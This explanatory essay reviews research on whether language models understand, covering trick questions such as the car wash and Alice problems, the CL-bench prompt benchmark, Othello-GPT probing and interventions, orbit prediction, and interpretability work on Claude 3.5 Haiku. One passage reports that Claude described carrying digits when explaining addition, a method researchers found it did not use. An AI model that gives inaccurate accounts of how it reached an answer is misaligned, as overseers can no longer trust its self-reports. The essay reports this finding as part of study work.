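The last two prompts also kept a minimal statement of which responses were possible.

So these models used what participants saw and won, and needed the instructions much less. Training should produce this, because ignoring part of a prompt worsens a model's predictions only as much as that part adds information the rest lacks. An experiment's instructions usually add little, because they are much the same for every participant and the record of a session usually makes the task clear.

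The models had never trained on prompts with the content removed, and such prompts made them predict worse than chance. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better, so the experiment doesn't show how much those sequences can predict. It also didn't test Centaur itself. But Oh and Gobet's result does show that the success Liu and Ding found with bare choices, on Centaur's four best tasks, was not typical of models trained in this way.

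Another way to prevent a model from using a person's habits is to have it produce a whole session by itself. Musslick (2025) distinguishes this from predicting a participant's next choice using the earlier ones. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a two-option gambling game this way, with no one else's choices to extend, it scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored the uncertain option about as much as people did.

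Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the critique but had no response before publication. In a later paper on a different subject, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), they report that fine-tuning also improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks from a larger collection of experiments, by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average. Oh and Gobet's smaller models transferred less well. All 14 of the models they trained did better than the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. Centaur and its relatives do use the prompt, but much of what they learned is specific to the kinds of experiment they trained on.

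### Alice's brothers and sisters

The Alice problem is a similar test whose question has a definite answer. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has seven, because Alice is his sister too. In general, if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, made four versions of the question by changing *N* and *M*, keeping both at 7 or below. The changes make the question no harder, so anyone who has found the rule will do equally well on all four. A 2023 release of GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. The researchers ran each version 60 times, so if GPT-4's true accuracy had been 50% on both, luck would rarely have moved either result by more than about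 13 percentage points. The swings in accuracy appeared whether the researchers told GPT-4 to think carefully, told it to give only a number, or did neither.

A model might have trouble with small sums or family relationships rather than with this problem in particular. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question.

| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
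| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | Family relationships |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | Choosing and doing a sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

The models answered all of these reliably, whatever the numbers. The last question has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. So the models had everything they needed to answer the original, but didn't always combine it correctly when the question was posed from the brother's point of view. When conventional models got the original question wrong, they often gave confident, plausible explanations for the wrong number.

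An average score would have hidden this pattern. A model that gets two versions right every time and two wrong every time scores 50%, as does a model that gets each version right half the time. Only the first model's success depends on the particular numbers, which should make no difference to the method. GPT-4 did not have robust competence on these questions.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, did clearly better on average. But the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and of DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely across some versions of the problem, including ones about friends and colleagues instead of siblings. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't tell from these results how current models would do.

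Testing current models on the original question wouldn't settle it either, because the question has been public since 2024 and may be in their training data. If it is, the test needs a new alteration. Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of the problem, and its accuracy rose from zero to a high level on all the variations. They also found signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on later ones.

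### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, another simple question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

The distance is a strong cue, since "walk" is the right answer to almost any other question about going 50 metres. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, which overrides that cue, but this is so obvious that the prompt doesn't mention it. The question is a natural alteration test because it looks like many other questions about short trips, but the purpose of the trip reverses the usual answer.

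Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models the question ten times each that month. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five answered "drive" every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. The five included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and much older model. GPT-5 answered "drive" seven times, and the newer GPT-5.2 never did.

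Some models gave the right answer for reasons that had little to do with the car. In a preliminary trial, Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, said "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In ten further attempts it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

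Sonar's explanation showed that it had said "drive" for bad reasons, but a model could also have bad reasons without revealing them. It might have learned that driving is the safer answer to this sort of question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a second alteration can expose this. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car, so a model that understood the first question should now say "walk".

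They first studied seven models whose parameters anyone can download. For distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated a score, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive". A positive score means that "walk" is more probable. For a trip to a coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows. For a trip to the car wash, it should be negative at every distance and change little.

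In all seven models, however, the car-wash score fell with distance in almost the same way as the coffee-shop score. The need for the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. In six models the drop was too small to overcome the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but for a similar reason. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as likely as driving. The car wash lowered its scores by an average of 2.5, which would bring this one down to about −1.6 and make driving five times as likely as walking. The model gave the right answer because it had only a weak preference for walking anywhere. The researchers made all seven models answer immediately, though, so these curves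 don't show what the models might conclude after reasoning.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which only one version had a hidden requirement. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which nearly all the judges agreed. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the option the requirement calls for, such as driving, in the versions with the requirement and in those without it.

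| | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement doesn't apply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| Human judges | 96 | 10 |

A perfect model would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second, while a model that always applied the requirement would score 100 in both. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on questions where the requirement applied, but fourth on both kinds of question combined. All ten models applied a requirement where there was none more often than they missed a real one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as the human judges did. That comparison slightly favours the judges, because the researchers used their agreement to decide which pairs to keep.

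These results are much better than the February headlines suggested, and better than a model could achieve by reacting only to a cue such as distance. But the models were still weak when something, like the car, had to be at the destination. In those cases they chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement, and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The tests used the versions available in July 2026.

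### Knowing a fact and using it

The models that answered "walk" surely had the information that a car wash needs a car. In one of Wunderlich's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then recommended walking.

Prompts that make a model start with the goal can get it to use such knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model was never right without other instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to only 30%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right in all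 100 trials with the same four-step instruction. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in real products, it worked in none of 20 trials with the first prompt and in six of 20 with the second.

Letting a model reason before it answers also helps, though not always. In May 2026, Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* tried the question once on each setting of many consumer chatbots. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 recommended walking with reasoning switched off and driving with it on. GPT-5.4 recommended walking either way. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on the setting that let it decide how long to think. One attempt per setting is too few to rank the models, and the puzzle was famous by then, so it may have been in some models' training data.

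In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 questions with impossible premises hidden among numbers, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or to use a lighter 50 metres underwater. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models in fewer than 30%. These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers revised the questions to make a strong model fail and kept the ones it failed.

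The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but carried out the task anyway on 44% of the questions, more often than it refused. In cases like these, models often answered correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task. The researchers conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

This fault is different from ignorance, because an internal model of car washes is of little use if a familiar pattern produces the answer first. So a tester who asks directly whether a car must be at a car wash will overestimate how reliably a system uses that fact.

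### Tasks that only the prompt can solve

The car wash question depends on a fact that the prompt leaves out. By contrast, a model can solve the tasks in a benchmark called CL-bench only by using information in the prompt. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long documents containing material that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Some documents are invented, such as the laws and past court cases of a fictional country. Others alter real facts or describe obscure or very recent ones. The documents come with 1,899 tasks, such as deciding a case under the fictional laws or finding a pattern in experimental data.

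When the researchers removed the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Since memory alone was rarely enough, nearly every success with the documents must have depended on reading them. The table gives scores from the original tests, which used models released in 2025.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 |
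| Average of ten models | 17.2 |

These scores are very low partly because the marking was strict. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and an answer had to meet all of them. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would fully solve only about 0.92^16.6, or 25%, of such tasks, so a score of 23.7% is compatible with answers that are mostly right. In one example, a user asked for a program to send dangerous cargo by drone and told the model to use a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contained no such command. But the alternative it offered left out the drone's number and the airspace request that the manual required.

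Some failures went beyond small slips like this. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document, 62% misapplied something, and many did both. About 35% broke formatting instructions, which may have little to do with understanding. Models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the document, solving about 12% of those tasks on average. Their scores also fell as the documents got longer. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

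Some of the altered facts also conflicted with what models had learned in training. McKenzie and colleagues had found that larger models did worse than smaller ones in this situation. To solve such a task, a model has to follow the document rather than its memory, so it cannot rely on retrieving a familiar answer. It could still solve some tasks by finding the relevant passage and copying it into a standard form.

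### People fall for trick questions too

People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions about the Bible. Wunderlich had 10,000 people choose between "walk" and "drive" for the car wash question, and only 71.5% chose "drive".

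This is a good reply to anyone who treats one wrong answer as proof that a model understands nothing. It also weakens the claim that people always notice the missing car, at least when they answer quickly and have no reason to care. Li and colleagues used trained judges and checked their answers for agreement. Those judges did far better on similar questions.

But the model and human results aren't directly comparable. Wunderlich says that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. The human figure of 71.5% comes from thousands of people answering once each. It could mean that everyone would be right about seven times in ten, or that 71.5% of people would always be right and the rest always wrong. A model that gives the wrong answer ten times out of ten has a stable tendency to give that answer to that prompt, so its error isn't a lapse of attention.

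People also have limited memory and get tired or bored, which explains many of their slips. These limits don't explain why a model answers "walk" to a two-line question, though it may have had no chance to reason first. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same time to think and then ask both to check their answers.

### What a failure reveals about the successes

When a model fails an alteration test, something other than the decisive fact determined its answer to that prompt. Whether this casts doubt on the model's earlier successes depends on whether the same cue could have produced them. Suppose walking is the right answer to 95 of every 100 everyday questions about short trips. A model that always says "walk" will score 95%. A model that works out what each trip requires but makes a random slip on one question in 20 will also score 95%. But on 20 questions where driving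 is right, the first model will get none right and the second will get about 19.

If the model fails all 20, its correct answers about trips to the coffee shop are no longer evidence of understanding, because the rule "short distance, so walk" would have produced them all. If it gets 19 right, the one failure is probably a slip. The models Li and colleagues tested fell between these extremes. They scored 73% on questions like the car wash, which is far too high for a model that always follows the distance and too low for one that only slips occasionally. Both the cue and the requirement affected their answers, and which had the stronger effect depended on the wording and the model.

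The same failure is no reason to doubt successes that the cue can't explain. A model's tendency to recommend walking short distances couldn't help it apply the laws of an invented country, and without the text of those laws it would have almost no chance of applying them correctly. GPT-4 counted the girls in Alice's family correctly whatever the numbers were, so its trouble with the question about her brother doesn't show that it was guessing about the girls.

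## What prediction leaves inside a network: Othello, orbits and Claude 3.5 Haiku

When GPT-4 counted the girls in Alice's family correctly, it could have used an internal record of the family or a rule that happened to suit the question. Varying the question helps distinguish these possibilities. Researchers who can inspect a network's internals can test this more directly by looking for the record and then changing it.

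### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to infer a fact from these numbers, such as whether a text mentions a bridge. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1 and 3 and a constant of 0.5, the total is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the output is "no".

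If a probe gives right answers for texts it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain the information. But the network may not use it, and a complicated probe may be computing the answer instead of reading it from the activations. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate simulation that has no variable for jet streams. A suitable program could still find jet streams in the simulation, but nobody would conclude that the simulation understands them.

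Researchers therefore follow a probe with an *intervention*. They change the activations so that the probe detects a different fact, let the network finish computing, and check whether the output fits the new fact. Forcing Claude's Golden Gate Bridge pattern to ten times its maximum was a crude intervention of this kind.

### A board the network never saw

Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy by the computer scientist Kenneth Li. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves in the board game Othello. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the current position. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the position the seeds now show.

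Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did the equivalent with a neural network in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

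The network had eight layers and the same general design as GPT-2. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and the data included no explicit information that the squares form a grid. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

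Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by training another one without any games that open with a disc on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. Even so, the new network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.5% on an untrained network.

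The researchers intervened by changing one disc in the network's internal record of the board. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves. They counted one error for each illegal move among the eight and another for the legal move it displaced. Over 1,000 boards, the average was 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move for every 17 boards. The network's original predictions, scored against the altered boards, averaged 2.68 errors.

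The most convincing result came from another 1,000 boards, where the average was only 0.06 errors. No legal game can reach these boards, so the network could not have retrieved a similar game that led to one.

The jet-stream objection was still possible because the probes had to be complicated. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. They chose these labels because the network has to predict both players' moves in turn, and the rules are the same for each player once the colours are swapped. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer.

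Changing the record also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of "your" discs into one of "mine" by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The resulting predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for the unaltered predictions. Erasing a disc led to even fewer errors, averaging 0.02.

Beckmann and Queloz also plotted the directions these probes use to read each square. Neighbouring squares lay next to each other, so the plot looked like the board. The researchers warn that the probing method may produce part of this pattern, because a fainter grid appears even when a probe reads random combinations of the moves. The interventions are stronger evidence. They show that the network uses its record of the board to choose moves, and so that next-token prediction can produce an internal model.

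### Hundreds of local rules

A person who follows an Othello game without a board would probably update a mental picture of the board one move at a time. The network has too few layers to do this. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need about 60 layers to apply the flips from 60 moves one after another, and this one has eight.

The Othello network seems to use many narrow rules instead. Beckmann and Queloz describe later research that found a rule for updating a few particular squares when a player takes A4 and certain neighbouring squares are full. Some neurons detect specific arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Others respond to how long the game has lasted and favour edge squares late in the game, when players are more likely to use them.

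Sometimes the network doesn't need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the network's record of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and the simpler rules.

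*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover the board even from a single-layer network. A single layer cannot perform a long chain of updates, so much of the board must be recoverable from quick estimates that the network makes in parallel.

Local rules can be exact, however. A move to an empty square is legal if a run of the opponent's discs starts next to that square and ends at one of the player's own discs. Across all directions and lengths, the 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns. A network that checked all 960 on the correct board would never choose an illegal move, because together these narrow checks make up Othello's rule for legal moves. An ordinary computer program also tests whether a move is legal through a series of checks like these.

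So finding local rules inside a network doesn't settle whether it is using a shortcut. Local rules may cover every case, but those that rely on what usually happens, like the rule about edge squares, will fail on unusual boards. The network very rarely predicts an illegal move, but a complete set of rules would never produce one.

Othello is also a very small world, with 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz caution that a network that can track this board might not be able to track events in the wider world. They also cite a 2025 study in which Yuan and Søgaard trained several larger language models on Othello and found very similar internal boards. *MetaOthello* (2026) continues this research with a controlled study of multiple world models in transformers.

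### What does a network assume when it generalises?

The interventions show that Othello networks use the board to predict moves. A person who knew the board could use it for other things too, such as working out who is winning. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

The test concerns a network's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when a few examples fit several rules. Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and can step left, step right or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position.

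1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the network on a small number of walks, each with the label of its final position.
3. They see which labels the network gives to other walks.
4. They repeat this with many different random labellings.

A network that generalises from position will give the two example walks the same label every time. It will also distinguish walks that end at different positions. The researchers score these two abilities separately, because a network that gave every walk the same label would be perfect on the first measure but fail the second. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

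They ran the test on the row of positions and on Othello, with games in place of walks and boards in place of positions. The table gives scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and updates a running summary.

| Network | Same state, same label | Different state, different label |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on five positions, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
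| Transformer on five positions, after next-token training | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM on five positions, after next-token training | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer on Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer on Othello, after next-token training | 0.70 | 0.62 |

All the trained networks predicted legal steps for the walker every time, but only the LSTM generalised largely by position. In Othello, next-token training barely changed the transformer's first score and lowered its second score, even though about 90% of its top predictions were legal moves.

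Vafa and colleagues then looked for what the networks used instead of the true state. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but recovered "enough of" the board, in their words, to get the legal moves exactly right. Recovering details that make no difference to the next move doesn't reduce the next-token training loss at that move.

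This result may be compatible with probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly. A probe learns from many labelled boards, while a network in Vafa and colleagues' test gets only a few examples of the new task. A network may contain a good record of the board but not use it first when learning something new. The networks in the later study also chose illegal moves far more often than Li's, and may have had less accurate records of the board.

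The researchers gave the Othello networks new tasks that depend only on the board, such as judging which player has more discs. Networks that scored better on the test of inductive bias also learned these tasks better.

### Planets without gravity

In the same paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. Kepler's geometric laws already predicted where planets would go, but Newton's also explained the motion and applied to many other things.

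Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force for our solar system, giving it the true value at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

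They next fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were physically meaningless. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Distance doesn't appear in that formula or in two of the others. The same search recovered Newton's law in every sample when the researchers applied it to a comparison program given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

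The comparison program had one important advantage over the transformer, which saw only positions and had little way to work out a planet's mass, because mass has almost no effect on a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. This may explain part of the transformer's failure to predict forces. But it doesn't explain why three of the formulas left out distance, since the distance between a planet and its sun can be calculated from their positions.

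The training task may also have been too easy to require learning about gravity. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet kept to the same ellipse. Once the network had seen enough positions to identify the ellipse and the planet's speed along it, Kepler's geometry was enough to predict the rest. If the planets had noticeably disturbed one another's orbits, fixed ellipses would have given wrong predictions, and a network that worked out the forces might have had an advantage.

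*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the finding but notes that the reason for the failure was unclear, and examines how inductive biases shape the world model that a transformer learns. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. That network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to find the law of gravitation. A network can therefore learn the law from orbital data if its design rules out enough alternatives.

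The orbit experiment is a strong counterexample to the claim that excellent prediction always produces the deepest explanation of the data. The transformer still learned something about orbits, since it could continue the paths of planets in solar systems that weren't in its training data, which memorised orbits wouldn't have let it do. Knowing Kepler's laws is also a form of understanding, though a more limited one than knowing Newton's.

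### Opening up a commercial model

Othello-GPT and the orbit network were small, and each learned a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the company released in October 2024. The model had been trained further after pretraining, so prediction alone may not account for what they found.

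A neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. So the researchers built a substitute model that roughly reproduced Claude's calculations using 30 million *features*. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, and people can often recognise what those texts have in common. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the substitute model, so they tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

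### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths at the same time, whereas pupils usually add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens.

- **Rough size.** Some features respond to numbers near 36 and others to numbers near 60. Together they activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Other features respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

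The answer has to end in 5 and lie near 92, which leaves 95. The rough path only needs to give an estimate less than five away from the true sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

The last-digit path is a lookup table with only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, but it gives the exact last digit of the sum for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. People who add on paper use the same table from memory.

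Claude also used this table outside arithmetic exercises, so it didn't need a separate rule for dates in citations. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the next measurement period was due to end at minute 45, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

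When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1. This is the method taught in school, but they found no sign that Claude had used it. A model learns to explain addition by predicting people's explanations, and it learns to add by getting sums right. Its explanation can therefore easily differ from its method, so even a good explanation is weak evidence of how the model got its answer.

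### A rhyme chosen before the line

The researchers also gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". Planning to end on "rabbit" also made Claude more likely to write "like" earlier in the line, which sets up a comparison with a starving rabbit.

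They then inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, Claude ended the next line with the inserted word, usually in a sentence that made sense. Changing these features elsewhere in the couplet did not affect the last word.

Networks trained on the path-star task failed to learn a similar skill, working out a distant point before writing the first step. A model gets more help from poems, because a line heading towards a rhyme differs from other lines in many of its words, so preparing at the line break can improve several predictions and not just the last. But Claude may not always prepare. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

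### From Dallas to Austin

In a third test, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph contained both a two-step path and a more direct one. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this path, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

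A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't produce "Sacramento", so the intervention shows that Claude's answer depended on an intermediate step. The researchers changed one fact and looked at one answer, which is only a small part of testing for an internal model of a whole prompt.

### How much of the model the study explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even for those prompts, they say, it captured only a small fraction of what Claude was doing. The substitute model leaves errors that they can't interpret, and it doesn't explain how Claude selects which earlier tokens to use. The examples show that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme or reaches a fact in two steps, but not how often it does.

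They also don't show how today's much stronger models do these things. The study does hint at the effect of scale. Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, it shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. If the trend continued, larger models would have more general features, but Lindsey and colleagues expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess in advance.

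### Three levels of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding to describe findings like these. They think understanding consists of grasping connections, and the levels differ in what a model connects.

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | Claude's Golden Gate Bridge pattern |
| State of the world | Things and facts, including facts that change | The Othello board; Dallas and Texas |
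| Principled | Many facts through one rule | A network that adds on a clock |

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round to 0 at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and later learned to solve sums it had not seen, a shift called grokking. Researchers who examined its workings found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers by combining their angles. The total wrapped round because angles start again after a full turn.

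To choose an answer to *a* + *b*, the network gives each candidate *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. The right answer always scores exactly 1. When *k* is 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. When *k* is 40, those two answers score about −0.61, but other wrong answers score well. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer scores well on all five.

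The network combines many mechanisms, and each circle alone would make mistakes. But it would be hard to call the result a shortcut, because the same formula describes every part and the total is right for every pair of numbers.

This level concerns principles a network has already learned. Beckmann and Queloz treat finding a new principle while answering a question as a separate ability. They note that language models had trouble with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, but later models have improved greatly on it.

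### Can a collection of narrow mechanisms understand?

Most of what a language model does is less tidy than adding on circles. Beckmann and Queloz call a model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised passages to general principles, and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. They cite a 2025 study that removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite texts and answer questions from memory, but it still reasoned logically and answered questions about a text in the prompt roughly as well as before.

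One reason to call such a mix a shortcut is that a good mechanism may not determine the answer. Researchers have found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than an argument of the same form that apples are fruits. This resembles the car wash problem, in which models had the relevant fact but followed a familiar pattern instead. People use rules of thumb too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also notice when they are doing so, set the rule aside and look for a simpler principle that explains more. A model's correct answers don't show whether it used a principle or many separate rules, so they are a weaker reason to trust it than a person's would be.

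On the other side, people's skills also consist of parts that understand nothing. No single brain cell can add, and a person who has memorised that 6 + 9 = 15 doesn't work it out each time. On this view, understanding depends on how the parts fit together. Neither Claude's rough estimate nor its table of last digits is adequate alone, but together they give the right sum for a reason that a mathematician could prove. Claude also uses the table in citations and astronomical records, so it is unlike a trick that works only on exam questions. Beckmann and Queloz themselves conclude that models can have forms of understanding, though very unlike ours.

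The second view is right that narrow parts don't make the whole a shortcut. But that doesn't mean every successful collection of them is a form of understanding. The orbit network also predicted extremely well, yet it produced a different law of force for each sample. The test for any given collection is how far it keeps working when the task changes.

Claude's two paths for addition are a sound method for small numbers but would be a poor shortcut for addition in general. For numbers below 100, it is easy to estimate the sum to within five. For two seven-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in two million. The model would then need other paths to handle the middle digits, whereas a pupil can add numbers of any length by carrying.

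## Machine-checked proofs of open problems

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to get only two digits right when it added 36 and 59. In 2026, much stronger models wrote mathematical proofs with hundreds of thousands of steps, where one wrong step would have invalidated the whole proof. Little is known about how the models found these proofs, but computers checked many of them line by line. The proofs are an extreme case of the long, specific and correct output that people cite as evidence of understanding.

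### The Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 372 results

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which for any number *s* above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, every input where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a simple estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than √*x*.

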